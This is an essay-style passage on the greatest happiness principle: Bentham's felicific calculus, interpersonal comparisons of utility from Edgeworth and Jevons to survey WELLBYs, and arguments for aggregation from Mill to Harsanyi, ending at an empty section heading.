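# The greatest happiness principle: adding happiness across persons, ranking pleasures, and preferences that can be changed

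## What does the greatest happiness principle say?

The greatest happiness principle is the central claim of utilitarianism, a family of moral theories that judge actions, laws and institutions by their effects on people's welfare. In its classical form, it requires us to produce the largest total happiness, with everyone's happiness counting equally. The English jurist and reformer Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) was the first to develop the principle systematically. John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), who grew up under Bentham's influence, wrote its most widely read defence.

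### The wording

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham began from the principle of utility, which "approves or disapproves of every action whatsoever" according to whether the action tends to raise or lower the happiness of whoever has an interest at stake. By "utility" he meant a thing's tendency to produce happiness or prevent unhappiness. He wrote that benefit, advantage, pleasure, good and happiness all come to the same thing in this context. He called a community a "fictitious body" whose interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it".

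Bentham recommended the name "greatest happiness principle" later, in a note to the 1823 edition. He thought the word "utility" did not point clearly enough to pleasure and pain, and did not make readers think about how many people had something at stake. In the same note, he called the greatest happiness of all those people the only right and proper end of human action, and of government in particular.

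Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), held that "actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", and wrong as they tend to produce the reverse. By happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. The standard is "the greatest amount of happiness altogether", not the agent's own happiness. Someone weighing his own happiness against another person's must therefore be as impartial as a benevolent onlooker with no stake in the outcome. Mill extended the principle, so far as the nature of things allows, to every creature that can feel.

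These statements differ slightly. In Bentham's 1789 wording, an action conforms to utility if it adds more happiness than it takes away, so an act with a net gain of 5 would pass even if an act with a net gain of 8 were available. In his later note, Bentham requires the greatest happiness, so the act with a gain of 5 would fail. Mill's "in proportion" seems to make rightness a matter of degree. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism*, the requirement to do the best act available became part of the archetype of the theory, even though Mill rejected it.

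### "The greatest happiness of the greatest number"

The phrase by which most people know the principle is older than Bentham and less clear than it sounds. An early English version appears in a 1725 passage by the moral philosopher Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746), included in Liberty Fund's *Francis Hutcheson's early formulation of the principle of "the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers"*. Hutcheson thought that the virtue of an action grows with the happiness it can be expected to produce for each person, multiplied by the number of people who enjoy it. Ten people gaining 3 units of happiness each would then match six people gaining 5 each. But he also allowed the "Dignity, or moral Importance of Persons" to make up for small numbers, an allowance that Bentham and Mill did not make because they counted everyone equally.

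Bentham seems not to have known Hutcheson's version. His most likely source was the Milanese law reformer Cesare Beccaria, whose book on crimes and punishments (1764) has the Italian phrase *la massima felicità divisa nel maggior numero*, literally "the greatest happiness *shared among* the greatest number". Schofield (2019), in *«The first steps rightly directed in the track of legislation»*, explains that the unknown English translator of 1767 wrote "of the greatest number" instead, perhaps because a shared maximum looked like a confusing mixture of adding happiness up and distributing it. Beccaria may well have meant that happiness should be shared. *Beccaria's Luxury of Comfort and Happiness of the Greatest Number* (2008) argues that, at least on luxury, he cared more about how happiness was distributed than about its total. Bentham adopted the English wording and in 1776 called it a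 "fundamental axiom".

The phrase is ambiguous because it contains two superlatives. It could mean the most happiness or the most people made happy. Suppose a decision affects three people, Anna, Boris and Clara, and we can score each one's happiness from −10 to 10, where 0 is neither happy nor unhappy.

| | Anna | Boris | Clara | Total | People made happier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
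| Option A | 6 | 6 | −2 | 10 | 2 |
| Option B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 1 |

Option A makes more people happier, while Option B produces more happiness in total, and the phrase gives no rule for weighing number against total. Judged by total happiness, Option A is worse than doing nothing, because Clara loses more than Anna and Boris gain together.

Bentham came to this view slowly. Burns, in *Happiness and Utility* (2005), shows that the phrase "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" is absent from the *Introduction* and becomes prominent again only in the 1820s, when Bentham had become a radical democrat and wanted a slogan against rulers who governed for their own benefit. In an 1822 manuscript he defended the phrase because one person's happiness is always liable to compete with another's, so a government cannot promise the greatest happiness of all and has to settle for that of the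 greatest number. By 1829 he had changed his mind. He argued that if a community is divided into a majority and a minority, and the minority's feelings are ignored, the community's total happiness will fall. As Burns reads him, he feared that the old wording would let a majority enslave the Catholics of Great Britain or the Protestants of Ireland. From then on he preferred to say only "the greatest happiness principle".

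His argument proves slightly less than he wanted. It gives a good reason to include the minority's feelings in the sum, but it doesn't guarantee that the sum will favour the minority. If option A had raised Anna and Boris to 8 each, the total would have been 14, which is higher than the total for doing nothing, even though Clara would still be at −2.

### The formula and the three choices inside it

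In its simplest form the principle ranks outcomes by one number:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Here W is the total welfare in an outcome, n is the number of people counted, and u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ are the welfare of each person. For Bentham, each u is a person's pleasures minus their pains. Everyone counts equally in the sense that no u has a multiplier. Hutcheson's allowance for dignity would have multiplied some of them by a number larger than 1.

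Anyone who writes this line down has made three choices, and it is possible to accept one and reject the next.

The first is what u measures. Bentham and Mill were hedonists, who held that pleasure and the absence of pain are all that makes a life go well for the person living it. (Mill added that some pleasures are higher in kind than others.) The main rival is the preference satisfaction theory, on which people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they prefer, whether or not getting it feels good. Economists tend to work with preferences because choices are far easier to observe than pleasure.

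The hedonist and preference accounts often agree, since people mostly want what they expect to enjoy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) offers a guess that they coincide about 90 percent of the time in its author's own case, and gives some examples where they disagree. The clearest is the experience machine, a device that would give a woman far more pleasure than her ordinary life could by feeding her experiences she would take for real. She understands the offer and refuses it because she wants to bring up her children, not merely to feel as if she were doing so. A hedonist has to conclude that she has chosen the worse life for herself, while a preference theorist can reply that she has chosen the better one because she is getting what she prefers. The essay's example of a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling is less clear,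 since he may take enough satisfaction in the fast to outweigh the hunger.

Preference theorists usually add that the preferences that count are the ones a person would have with better information and clearer thinking. A thirsty man who reaches for a glass of poison, not knowing what it is, does not prefer to drink it in this sense. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay concedes that a person's preferences can be idealised in more than one way, and that different ways can give very different answers. Adaptive preferences, which people form or weaken in response to what they can get, are a problem for both hedonism and preference satisfaction theory, because neither theory in its simple form takes account of how a pleasure or a preference came about.

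The second choice is how to compare one person's welfare with another's. Adding Anna's 6 to Clara's −2 makes sense only if a point means the same for both. If four of Clara's points equal one of Anna's or Boris's, her scores have to be divided by four, and the totals become 9 for doing nothing, 11.5 for option A and 9.75 for option B. Option A now wins, though no one's own ranking of the three outcomes has changed. Which option wins can therefore depend on the exchange rate between persons, and choices alone do not reveal that rate. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that a consistent person's preferences among gambles can be represented on a numerical scale, but if the numbers u fit those preferences, so do the numbers a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. The theorem does not fix the size of each person's unit, so adding welfare across persons requires a further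 judgement.

The third choice is how to combine the results, which philosophers call aggregation. Adding is only one method. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 give the same total as scores of 10, 10 and −5, so anyone who looks only at W must be indifferent between them, but someone who ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares will prefer the first. One can also divide W by n and maximise the average. For a fixed group of people this gives the same ranking as the total, but the two rankings can differ when a decision affects how many people there will be.

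### Criterion and decision procedure

One objection to the principle is that people don't have time to calculate how an act will affect happiness before they act. Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* that people already have rules against murder, theft and lying, which sum up a very long experience of how such acts affect human happiness. He compared this to sailors going to sea with the Nautical Almanack already calculated. Later philosophers describe his reply as relying on a distinction between a criterion, which is what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is the method people should use to decide what to do.

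Mill also did not ask people to act from a wish to maximise happiness. He thought that 99% of our actions come from motives other than duty, and rightly so, provided duty does not forbid them. In his view, a man who saves someone from drowning does the right thing even if he only hopes for a reward. Bentham proposed seven dimensions for measuring a pleasure or pain, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), he also regarded the full calculation as an ideal to approximate and thought that the known tendencies of actions were a sufficient guide in most situations. His civil law pursued happiness through the subordinate ends of security, subsistence, abundance and equality, in that order.

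The distinction answers the complaint about time, but the criterion is still needed because rules conflict and have exceptions. Mill accepted that one may sometimes lie, for instance to keep bad news from a person who is dangerously ill, and he expected the principle of utility to settle the limits of such exceptions. Burns finds the principle remote from the situations in which individuals face moral choices, though he thinks it makes much better sense as a guide to law and social policy. Mill would have partly agreed, since he thought only people whose actions affect society at large need to think habitually about the public good.

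### The total as an objective

Those people can also use W as an objective, not only as a standard for judging what they have done. An objective is the quantity that a person, an institution or a machine is set to maximize. To use W this way, they list the available options, estimate each person's u under each one, add up the estimates for each option, and pick the option with the largest sum. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Edgeworth posed this kind of mathematical problem, that of finding the distribution of means and of labour, and the quality and number of the population, "so that there may be the greatest possible happiness".

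Edgeworth was prepared to adjust the population as well as wages and work, so both n and the kind of people who enjoy or suffer are open to change. The formula gives a maximiser no reason to prefer one way of raising W to another. Giving people more of what they like raises W, and so does getting them to like what they have. The founders of the theory regarded the second method as legitimate. Bentham wanted governments to use histories, novels and plays to teach people to take pleasure in benevolence, and Mill wanted education and public opinion to tie each person's idea of his own happiness firmly to the good of the whole.

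Anyone trying to increase W also needs a figure for every u, and usually has to use a substitute such as reported satisfaction or observed choices, so the calculated W is only as reliable as that substitute.

Critics have attacked the principle on several of these points. Some deny that one person's gain can make up for another person's loss, in which case no one is obliged to increase the total. Others argue that pleasures can't be added up if some rank above others, as Mill believed. Still others object that changing what people want can make them more satisfied, so a higher total need not mean that anyone's life has gone better. Many have also complained that "utility" is too vague to rule out harm, since almost any harm is useful to someone.

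## How did Bentham propose to measure and add pleasures?

Bentham set out his method for legislators in the fourth chapter of the *Introduction*. Legislators aim to promote people's pleasures and also use pleasures and pains as tools, so they have to know how much each is worth.

### The seven dimensions

Bentham argued that the value of a single pleasure or pain to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Judging an act also requires considering what is likely to follow that pleasure or pain. A pleasure has fecundity if it is likely to lead to more pleasures, and purity if it is unlikely to lead to pains. A fecund pain is likely to lead to more pains, and a pure pain is unlikely to lead to pleasures. The pleasure of an evening's drinking is impure because it is likely to lead to a hangover. When an act affects several people, Bentham adds a seventh dimension,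 extent, which is the number of people affected. In a footnote to a later edition, he added verses to help readers memorise the list, beginning "Intense, long, certain, speedy, fruitful, pure".

The sums then go in this order:

1. Take one of the people whom the act affects most directly, and value each pleasure and each pain that it produces for that person at first.
2. Value the pleasures and pains that come later.
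3. Add up the pleasures, add up the pains, and take the balance. This gives the act's good or bad tendency for that person.
4. Repeat the process for everyone else whose interests are at stake.
5. Add the balances of those who gain, add the balances of those who lose, and compare the two.

Fecundity and purity enter the calculation only at step 2, as later pleasures and pains with values of their own. Someone who gave a pleasure extra value for its fecundity and also counted the later pleasures would count those later pleasures twice. Bentham seems to have seen this problem, since he wrote that these two dimensions strictly belong to the act, not the pleasure.

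Nearness is harder to defend. Warke (2000), in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*, reports that Bentham later used the prevailing rate of interest to discount distant pleasures. At 5% a year, a pleasure worth 100 units today would be worth about 95 if it came a year from now. But next year's pleasure will presumably feel just as good when it comes. If delay matters only because it makes the pleasure less certain, Bentham's separate measure of certainty already accounts for it.

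Bentham treated the full procedure as an ideal and did not expect anyone to follow it before every moral judgement, law or court decision.

### A worked example

Suppose a town is deciding whether to hold a fair. The fair would give each of 100 visitors 2 units of pleasure an hour for 3 hours, with a probability of 0.9 because rain might spoil the day. The noise would cause each of 4 neighbours 10 units of pain an hour for 6 hours, whatever the weather. Everything happens on the same day and has no later effects, so we can ignore nearness, fecundity and purity.

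| | People | Units an hour | Hours | Probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 100 | +2 | 3 | 0.9 | +540 |
| Neighbours | 4 | −10 | 6 | 1 | −240 |

The balance is +300, so the town should hold the fair. Each neighbour loses 60 units and each visitor can expect to gain only 5.4, but there are 25 times as many visitors as neighbours.

Suppose we have misjudged the neighbours, and one of their units is really worth three of the visitors'. Their loss rises from 240 to 720, the balance becomes −180, and the town should cancel the fair. The verdict changes once a neighbour's unit is worth more than 2.25 of a visitor's (540 divided by 240).

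The town could check most of the table by counting the people, timing the noise and looking up how often it rains. It could not check the 2 or the 10, because nobody has supplied a common unit for measuring them.

Bentham's defence of his method has the same gap. He argued that the method was nothing new, since people already value a piece of land by how long they will hold it, how certain they are to get it and how soon. But he admitted that buyers never think about the intensity of the pleasures the land will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it. The land market is therefore good evidence that people can take duration, certainty and nearness into account, but no evidence that they can put a number on intensity.

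### Bentham's doubts about his own arithmetic

Bentham knew that intensity was hard to measure. In 1822, as Warke notes, he called it "not susceptible of precise expression" and said that the other dimensions were. *Bentham on Mensuration* (Quinn, 2013) cites in detail some manuscripts in which he goes further. In one, he contrasts money, which we can divide into parts and count, with pleasure and pain, which we can't. In an essay on lotteries, he compares the long pleasure of hoping to win with the brief pain of drawing a blank. He concedes that it is hard to set up an equation between a feeling that matters mainly for its intensity and one that matters mainly for its duration. He still makes the sensible judgement, without any arithmetic, that the moment of regret doesn't outweigh the weeks of hope, even for a melancholy person.

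Money was Bentham's best candidate for a measure. He thought it directly measured the pleasure we give by handing it over and the pain we cause by taking it away, and that it could also measure pleasures and pains with other causes. The town could ask what the visitors would pay for the fair and what the neighbours would accept to put up with it. The answers would be in a common unit, but the unit would be one of money rather than pleasure. A rich visitor may offer £50 for an afternoon, while a poor one who enjoys it just as much can offer only £5. Bentham also accepted that money cannot always measure an injury such as damage to someone's honour.

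Bentham was frank about the difficulty of adding happiness across persons. In a remark that Binmore (2009) uses as the epigraph to *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he wrote that one man's happiness will never be another man's, and that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". He went on to say that, although adding the happiness of different people may be a fiction strictly speaking, all political reasoning stops unless we allow it. Mitchell (1918), in *Bentham's felicific calculus*, discusses the passage and treats such addition as one of the postulates on which the calculus depends.

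Bentham defended treating different people's units of pleasure as equal by saying that mathematicians do something similar when they assume that chances are equal. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the mathematicians' assumption can be tested. No real die is perfectly fair, but we can roll one 10,000 times and estimate how unfair it is. We don't yet have observations that show how wrong we are to treat a neighbour's unit as equal to a visitor's.

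In a French manuscript on civil law that Quinn quotes, Bentham gives a further reason for going ahead. He sets aside each individual's peculiar sensibility because it is inscrutable, and because he could not otherwise form any general propositions. He accepts that legislators cannot see into people's minds and concludes that they should treat people as alike.

### Whether one person's pleasures form a sum

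F. H. Bradley, in *Ethical Studies* (1876), and T. H. Green, in *Prolegomena to Ethics* (1883), objected that even one person's pleasures cannot be added, because pleasures perish as we feel them. Monday's pleasure has gone by the time Tuesday's occurs, so no one ever has both together. A sum of pleasures is not itself a pleasure, so if pleasure is the only thing worth having, it is unclear why anyone should want the sum.

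Hastings Rashdall, who was not a hedonist, replied in his 1899 article *Can There Be a Sum of Pleasures?*. He agreed that nobody enjoys the sum all at once, but argued that people can still judge that one holiday would contain more pleasure on the whole than another, and choose it for that reason. This seems right, since a walk of 20 miles is longer than a walk of 10 even though nobody walks all 20 miles at once.

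Rashdall's reply shows that we can compare stretches of pleasure, but the calculus also requires us to say how many times greater one is than another. For the fair, we had to assume that the neighbours' discomfort was five times as intense as the visitors' enjoyment. The economist W. S. Jevons, in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), thought we can seldom or never say that one pleasure is an exact multiple of another, even when both are our own. But a person can tell when two pleasures are about equal, as a worker does when he can't decide whether another hour's pay is worth another hour's work.

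### The search for a unit

Counting small increments of pleasure gives a scale if the increments are equal. Edgeworth proposed the just perceivable increment, the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice, as the unit. He took the idea from psychologists such as Gustav Fechner, who had measured sensations by finding the smallest differences people could detect. If one pleasure is 30 increments above zero and another is 10, then one person enjoying the larger pleasure counts for as much as three people enjoying the smaller one for the same time. Total happiness is the number of people multiplied by the duration and degree of their enjoyment, added up as each of these changes.

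This works across persons only if one person's smallest noticeable step is worth the same as another's. Edgeworth laid this down as a first principle but had no proof of it. The number of steps someone can tell apart may measure discernment rather than pleasure. A trained musician can hear differences between two performances that most of the audience miss, but doesn't necessarily enjoy the concert more.

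The unit also had consequences that Bentham would have disliked. Edgeworth thought people differed in their capacity for happiness, and concluded that those with more capacity should get more of the means to it, with equal shares only for people of equal capacity. He had no measurement of this capacity and was willing to estimate it by how high someone stood "in the scale of evolution", so prejudice could easily take the place of measurement.

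Jevons denied that any such unit was available. He argued that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, and that if it were more sensitive to everything in the same ratio, we could never discover the difference. Choices could not reveal it, since they don't determine the size of each person's unit. "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind", he wrote, so there could be no common denominator of feeling. He reached the opposite conclusion from Bentham using almost the same premise. Yet he accepted utilitarianism as a moral theory. He didn't think economics needed to compare people, because each person weighs their motives only against each other.

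Jevons's argument is strongest against someone who relies only on choices. Edgeworth cited the psychologist Alexander Bain, who held that we should take the same outward signs as evidence of the same inner states, while allowing for some people being more demonstrative than others. If two people of similar build burn their hands on the same stove and both scream, it would be strange to suppose that one feels a thousandth of the other's pain. Their similar reactions make some ratios between their pains much more likely than others, though they don't prove that the two feel the same.

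In the 1930s most economists sided with Jevons. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that diminishing marginal utility (the idea that each extra pound matters less to someone than the last) does not show that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, since that would require comparing different people. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938) he called the practical implications of the dispute very slender, though readers have often taken him to mean that such comparisons are worthless. In the same article, as quoted by Mises Wire, he described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and said that calculations which do not treat people as if they were equal are, in most cases, morally revolting. This is close to Bentham's position, since both men thought that equal treatment was an assumption we bring to the sum and that we should make it.

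Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, argue that economics lost something when it gave up these comparisons. Ordinary people make them whenever they give a present or bargain generously, without waiting for scientific proof. Edgeworth had allowed for this by describing a trader who maximises his own utility plus some fraction of the other party's. But such conduct doesn't reveal the missing unit either, because if we halve the numbers on the other party's scale and double the fraction, the trader behaves exactly as before.

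Economists who avoid comparing happiness between people can still call a change an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. But they cannot use this rule to assess the fair, which makes four people worse off, unless the visitors pay the neighbours enough to win their consent. Ng (2024) points out in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that most public decisions also make some people worse off.

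Ng also tries to derive Edgeworth's principle from a weaker axiom, which is roughly that society is better off if at least half its members notice an improvement and none of the others notices a loss. If social welfare varies smoothly, it follows that a change that makes half the people better off and the other half worse off, each by an amount just too small to notice, leaves social welfare unchanged.

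In a group of four people, P, Q, R and S, one change raises P and Q by one of these tiny steps each and lowers R and S by one each. A second change raises P and R by one step each and lowers Q and S by one each. Together, the changes leave Q and R where they started, P up two steps and S down two. Neither change alters social welfare, so taking two steps from S and giving them to P doesn't alter it either. P and S could be any two people, so a step must count the same for everyone, and social welfare is the plain sum.

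The proof is neat, but I doubt that it would move someone who agreed with Jevons.

Suppose the smallest loss S can notice matters far more than the smallest gain P can notice. A loss just below S's threshold might then outweigh a gain that P does notice, and the axiom would be false. Anyone who accepts the axiom therefore already assumes that the smallest noticeable change has about the same value for everyone.

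Ng's appeal to common sense is harder to reject. Most people would agree that being thrown into boiling water would be at least a hundred times worse for you than an ant bite would be for me. So comparison between persons is possible in principle, and Jevons's claim is too strong. But the fair example depends on a factor of 2.25, and common sense is much less reliable for differences that small.

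Warke suggests that Bentham's rule that everybody counts for one can itself set the unit of measurement. In his example, Ben and Geri can visit either an exhibition of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs, some of which Ben finds impious, or a smaller exhibition of Ansel Adams's photographs. Warke gives each person weights for the pleasure of looking, the pleasure of company and the pain of impiety. He scales them so that each person's weights add up to 1, with the pain counted as negative.

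| | Ben | Geri | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapplethorpe | 6.8 | 7.2 | 14 |
| Adams | 9 | 6 | 15 |

Adams wins. But Ben's weights are 0.3, 1.2 and −0.5, and we could just as well ignore the minus sign when scaling them. They then add up to 2, so we halve Ben's scores, while Geri's stay the same because she doesn't mind impiety. The totals become 10.6 for Mapplethorpe and 10.5 for Adams, so Mapplethorpe wins instead. Both methods treat Ben and Geri equally in some sense, so we can't use the rule that everybody counts for one to choose between the methods.

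### What happiness surveys measure

Governments now have a great deal of survey data, which Bentham lacked. The World Happiness Report relies on a survey question in which people imagine a ladder, with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst at 0, and say which step they are on. In the 2025 edition the average was about 7.7 in Finland and 1.4 in Afghanistan.

Some researchers add these answers up much as Edgeworth would have. Their unit is the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. A chapter of the 2025 report uses it to compare how much happiness different charities produce for the same donation.

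Some evidence suggests that the numbers are informative. In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald analysed surveys that had followed people in three countries over several decades. They reported that people who gave lower scores were more likely to leave their jobs, partners or neighbourhoods later. The relationship was close to a straight line, which suggests that a step near the bottom of the scale means roughly as much as a step near the top, at least on average.

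A step on the scale may also mean different things to different people. One person may say 7 where another who feels the same says 8. Researchers can correct for part of this by asking everyone to rate the same short description of an invented person's life, then adjusting the scores of those who rate it unusually high or low. This addresses differences in how people use numbers, but it can't detect Jevons's person who feels everything more strongly, since she might rate both the description and her own life as everyone else does.

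The surveys also measure how people judge their lives, whereas Bentham wanted to add pleasures and pains. A woman who is proud of a hard life may place herself higher on the ladder than her pleasures and pains would justify. One noisy afternoon would hardly change how people rate their lives as a whole, so the town would have to ask visitors and neighbours how they felt during the fair itself.

So the unit in surveys is a convention. Those who use it agree to treat one person's point as equal to another's, as Bentham and Robbins recommended, and they have far better data to add up. How much the convention matters depends on the decision. If one charity produces a hundred times as many points as another for the same money, the ranking stays the same even if one group's points are worth three times the other's, but the same error would reverse the decision about the fair.

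## Why should one person's gain make up for another's loss?

Suppose we had a common unit for measuring everyone's happiness. The town would then know that the fair gives its visitors 540 units of pleasure and takes 240 from the neighbours. But the neighbours get nothing in exchange for their bad afternoon, so a utilitarian still has to explain why the visitors' gain makes up for the neighbours' loss.

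Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify adding people's welfare rather than combining it in some other way. Mill did offer an argument for adding.

### Mill's proof and the letter to Jones

In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill held that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. He added that each of us desires our own happiness. He concluded that "each person's happiness is a good to that person", and that the general happiness is therefore "a good to the aggregate of all persons".

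Many philosophers called this a fallacy. J. S. Mackenzie said that Mill had wrongly inferred something about a whole from facts about its parts. He argued that the aggregate of all persons is not itself a person, so nothing can be good to it, and that Mill's argument would work only if all human minds were combined into one. John Dewey pointed out that each person's wish for his own happiness doesn't show that he wishes for anyone else's. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought the argument had a gap because many desires for different parts of the general happiness don't add up to anyone's desire for the whole. He filled it with a principle he considered self-evident, that one person's good matters no more than another's from an impartial point of view.

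Seth (1908), in *The Alleged Fallacies in Mill's "Utilitarianism"*, collected these charges and replied that the critics had misread the passage. Mill never says that the general happiness is a good to each individual. Seth thought Mill was defending only hedonism at this point, arguing that if each person's good is happiness, the good of all of them together must also be happiness.

Mill had already explained this sentence privately to Henry Jones, a Bristol schoolteacher who wrote to him about it in June 1868. In his reply, included in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVI*, Mill said he did not mean that every human being's happiness is a good to every other, though he thought it would be in a good state of society and education. He meant only that since A's happiness is a good, B's a good and C's a good, "the sum of all these goods must be a good". The letter was first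 published in 1910, so none of these critics had seen it.

The letter shows that Mill did not make the mistake that Dewey found, but it doesn't defend the hard part of his argument, where he moves from "a good to A" to "a good" and then adds such goods together. A mother of three can agree that each child's happiness is a good, and that it is good for all three to be happy, without agreeing that a large gain for the eldest makes up for the misery of the youngest.

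### "Everybody to count for one"

Later in the book, Mill addresses the question more directly in a footnote replying to Herbert Spencer, who had objected that the principle of utility depends on a prior principle, that everybody has an equal right to happiness. Mill answered that the principle requires only that a given amount of happiness is worth the same whoever feels it, and that this is the principle of utility itself, not an extra premise. His answer gives no further reason to anyone who thinks it matters whether the person who gains is the person who loses.

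Mill summed up the idea in a saying he attributed to Bentham, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". According to Guidi's *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, the only similar wording in Bentham's works is in the *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, which Mill edited as a young man.

The saying means that a unit of happiness for Anna matters exactly as much as a unit for Boris, not that everyone should get an equal share. Equal shares of money follow only if each extra pound brings a person less happiness than the last, and if everyone gets the same happiness from the same amount. Moving a pound from a richer person to a poorer one then raises total happiness until the two have equal amounts. Bentham accepted both assumptions, but he also thought that taking people's property causes disappointment and alarm, which limits how far a government should redistribute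 it. In a manuscript from around 1789, he wrote that everyone has an equal right to all the happiness that his nature is capable of. He supposed there, as in his work on civil law, that all people are equally capable of happiness.

Edgeworth rejected that supposition. We can see what difference this makes by dividing £100 between Anna and Boris. Boris's happiness is the square root of the pounds he receives, and Anna's is twice the square root of hers. If they get £50 each, Anna has 14.1 units and Boris 7.1, or 21.2 in total. Giving Anna £80 and Boris £20 produces the largest possible total, 22.4, with 17.9 units for her and 4.5 for him. Anna gets twice as much happiness as Boris from any given amount, and she ends up with four times his money and four times his happiness, even though a unit of her happiness counts the same as a unit of his.

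Edgeworth therefore wanted to replace Bentham's rule with "every just perceivable increment of pleasure to count for one". According to Guidi, Edgeworth concluded that the people most capable of work should do so much more that they suffer more fatigue than others, and that people with a greater capacity for happiness might get extra votes. He also thought that in a crowded world, people below a certain level of capacity should have no children. He accepted that the lower classes might have to lose some happiness for the sake of the higher, but not to the point of starvation, partly because the pleasures of the most favoured would count for little against such hardship.

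Anyone who objects that Edgeworth could not measure these capacities concedes that adding up happiness would justify his conclusion if the evidence supported him. The philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gets more out of everything than anyone else does, takes the same reasoning to its limit. Sidgwick added a principle of equality to the principle of utility, but he needed it to choose between distributions with the same total. It would not help Boris, because the total is larger when Anna gets £80.

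### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi tried to supply what Mill's proof lacks, an argument for adding. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, starts from choices under risk. Call any option a lottery if it leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. In the version of the theorem that later writers usually discuss, there are three assumptions:

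1. Each person ranks lotteries consistently, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. We can then give each outcome a number u for that person, and the value of a lottery to the person is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The ranking of lotteries from society's point of view is consistent in the same sense, with numbers W.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too. If someone prefers the first and everyone else either agrees or is indifferent, society prefers the first. Economists call this a Pareto condition.

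It follows that there are positive numbers a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, and a constant b, such that

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The constant makes no difference to the ranking, so social value is in effect a weighted sum of individual utilities.

The result is surprising because none of the assumptions involves adding. An example shows how it works. Suppose a policy called East gives Anna 10 and Boris 0, West gives Anna 0 and Boris 10, and Middle gives them 5 each. A coin toss between East and West is worth 5 on average to each of them, so both are indifferent between the toss and Middle. The third assumption implies that society must be indifferent too. The second implies that the toss's social value is halfway between those of East and West, so Middle's social value must also be halfway between them. The same reasoning applies to other outcomes and other odds, and only a weighted sum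 fits all the cases.

So if East and West are equally good, Middle is no better than either, even though only Middle leaves nobody at 0. An egalitarian will object that although Anna and Boris may be indifferent between Middle and the toss, we know the toss will leave one of them with nothing, and that seems a good reason for society to prefer Middle. Greaves accepts that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to reject this form of the third assumption.

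The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption in 1967. If Anna and Boris both need a medicine and there is only one dose, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to Anna. But if it is equally good for either of them to have it, the second assumption implies that the toss is no better than giving it to her.

The three assumptions together don't lead to Bentham's sum, because the theorem doesn't fix the weights. Harsanyi says in a note that his postulates allow other considerations to influence the relative weights. If society only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is, a weight can be negative, so that society does better when Clara does worse. The weights also depend on each person's scale, so if we double all of Anna's numbers, we have to halve her weight to keep the ranking the same.

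Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He asked us to imagine choosing between societies when we had an equal chance of being any member, with that person's tastes and circumstances. He argued that someone choosing this way would maximise average utility. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment but concluded that the choosers would try to make the worst position as good as possible, so the thought experiment alone doesn't establish equal weights.

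The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether Harsanyi's "utility" measures welfare at all, since it represents how people choose between lotteries. Suppose Boris is indifferent between a safe job and a coin toss between his worst outcome, scored 0, and his best, scored 10. The safe job then has a utility of 5. But perhaps Boris is cautious, and the job would give him a welfare of only 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. If everyone is like him, Harsanyi's sum counts a rise in welfare from 0 to 3 the same as a rise from 3 to 10. It therefore gives extra weight to people who are badly off, which Bentham's sum doesn't do. Sen objected that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could be added up to give social welfare.

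Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, supply a link between Harsanyi's utilities and welfare. They imagine an observer who, like Bentham, ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and they suppose that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The observer then ranks riskless outcomes both by total welfare and by a weighted sum of Harsanyi's utilities. They prove that, given enough variety in the possible outcomes, the two rankings can agree only if each person's welfare and utility are the same quantity, apart from the choice of unit and zero. Any social ranking that meets Harsanyi's conditions is therefore based on a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may be unequal. The proof is persuasive for a utilitarian who already wants to apply those conditions to risk. Someone who accepts the example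 of the cautious Boris will deny that the ranking can be extended in this way.

Greaves thinks that Sen and Weymark have started "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before the 1940s words like "well-being" did not refer to one exact scale, so nobody had settled whether a step from 0 to 3 was larger or smaller than one from 3 to 7. Harsanyi was therefore entitled to choose a precise scale and ask whether utilitarianism is true on it. This seems a fair defence, but it also makes the argument depend more on his assumptions about risk, which now help determine what we are adding.

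### The separateness of persons

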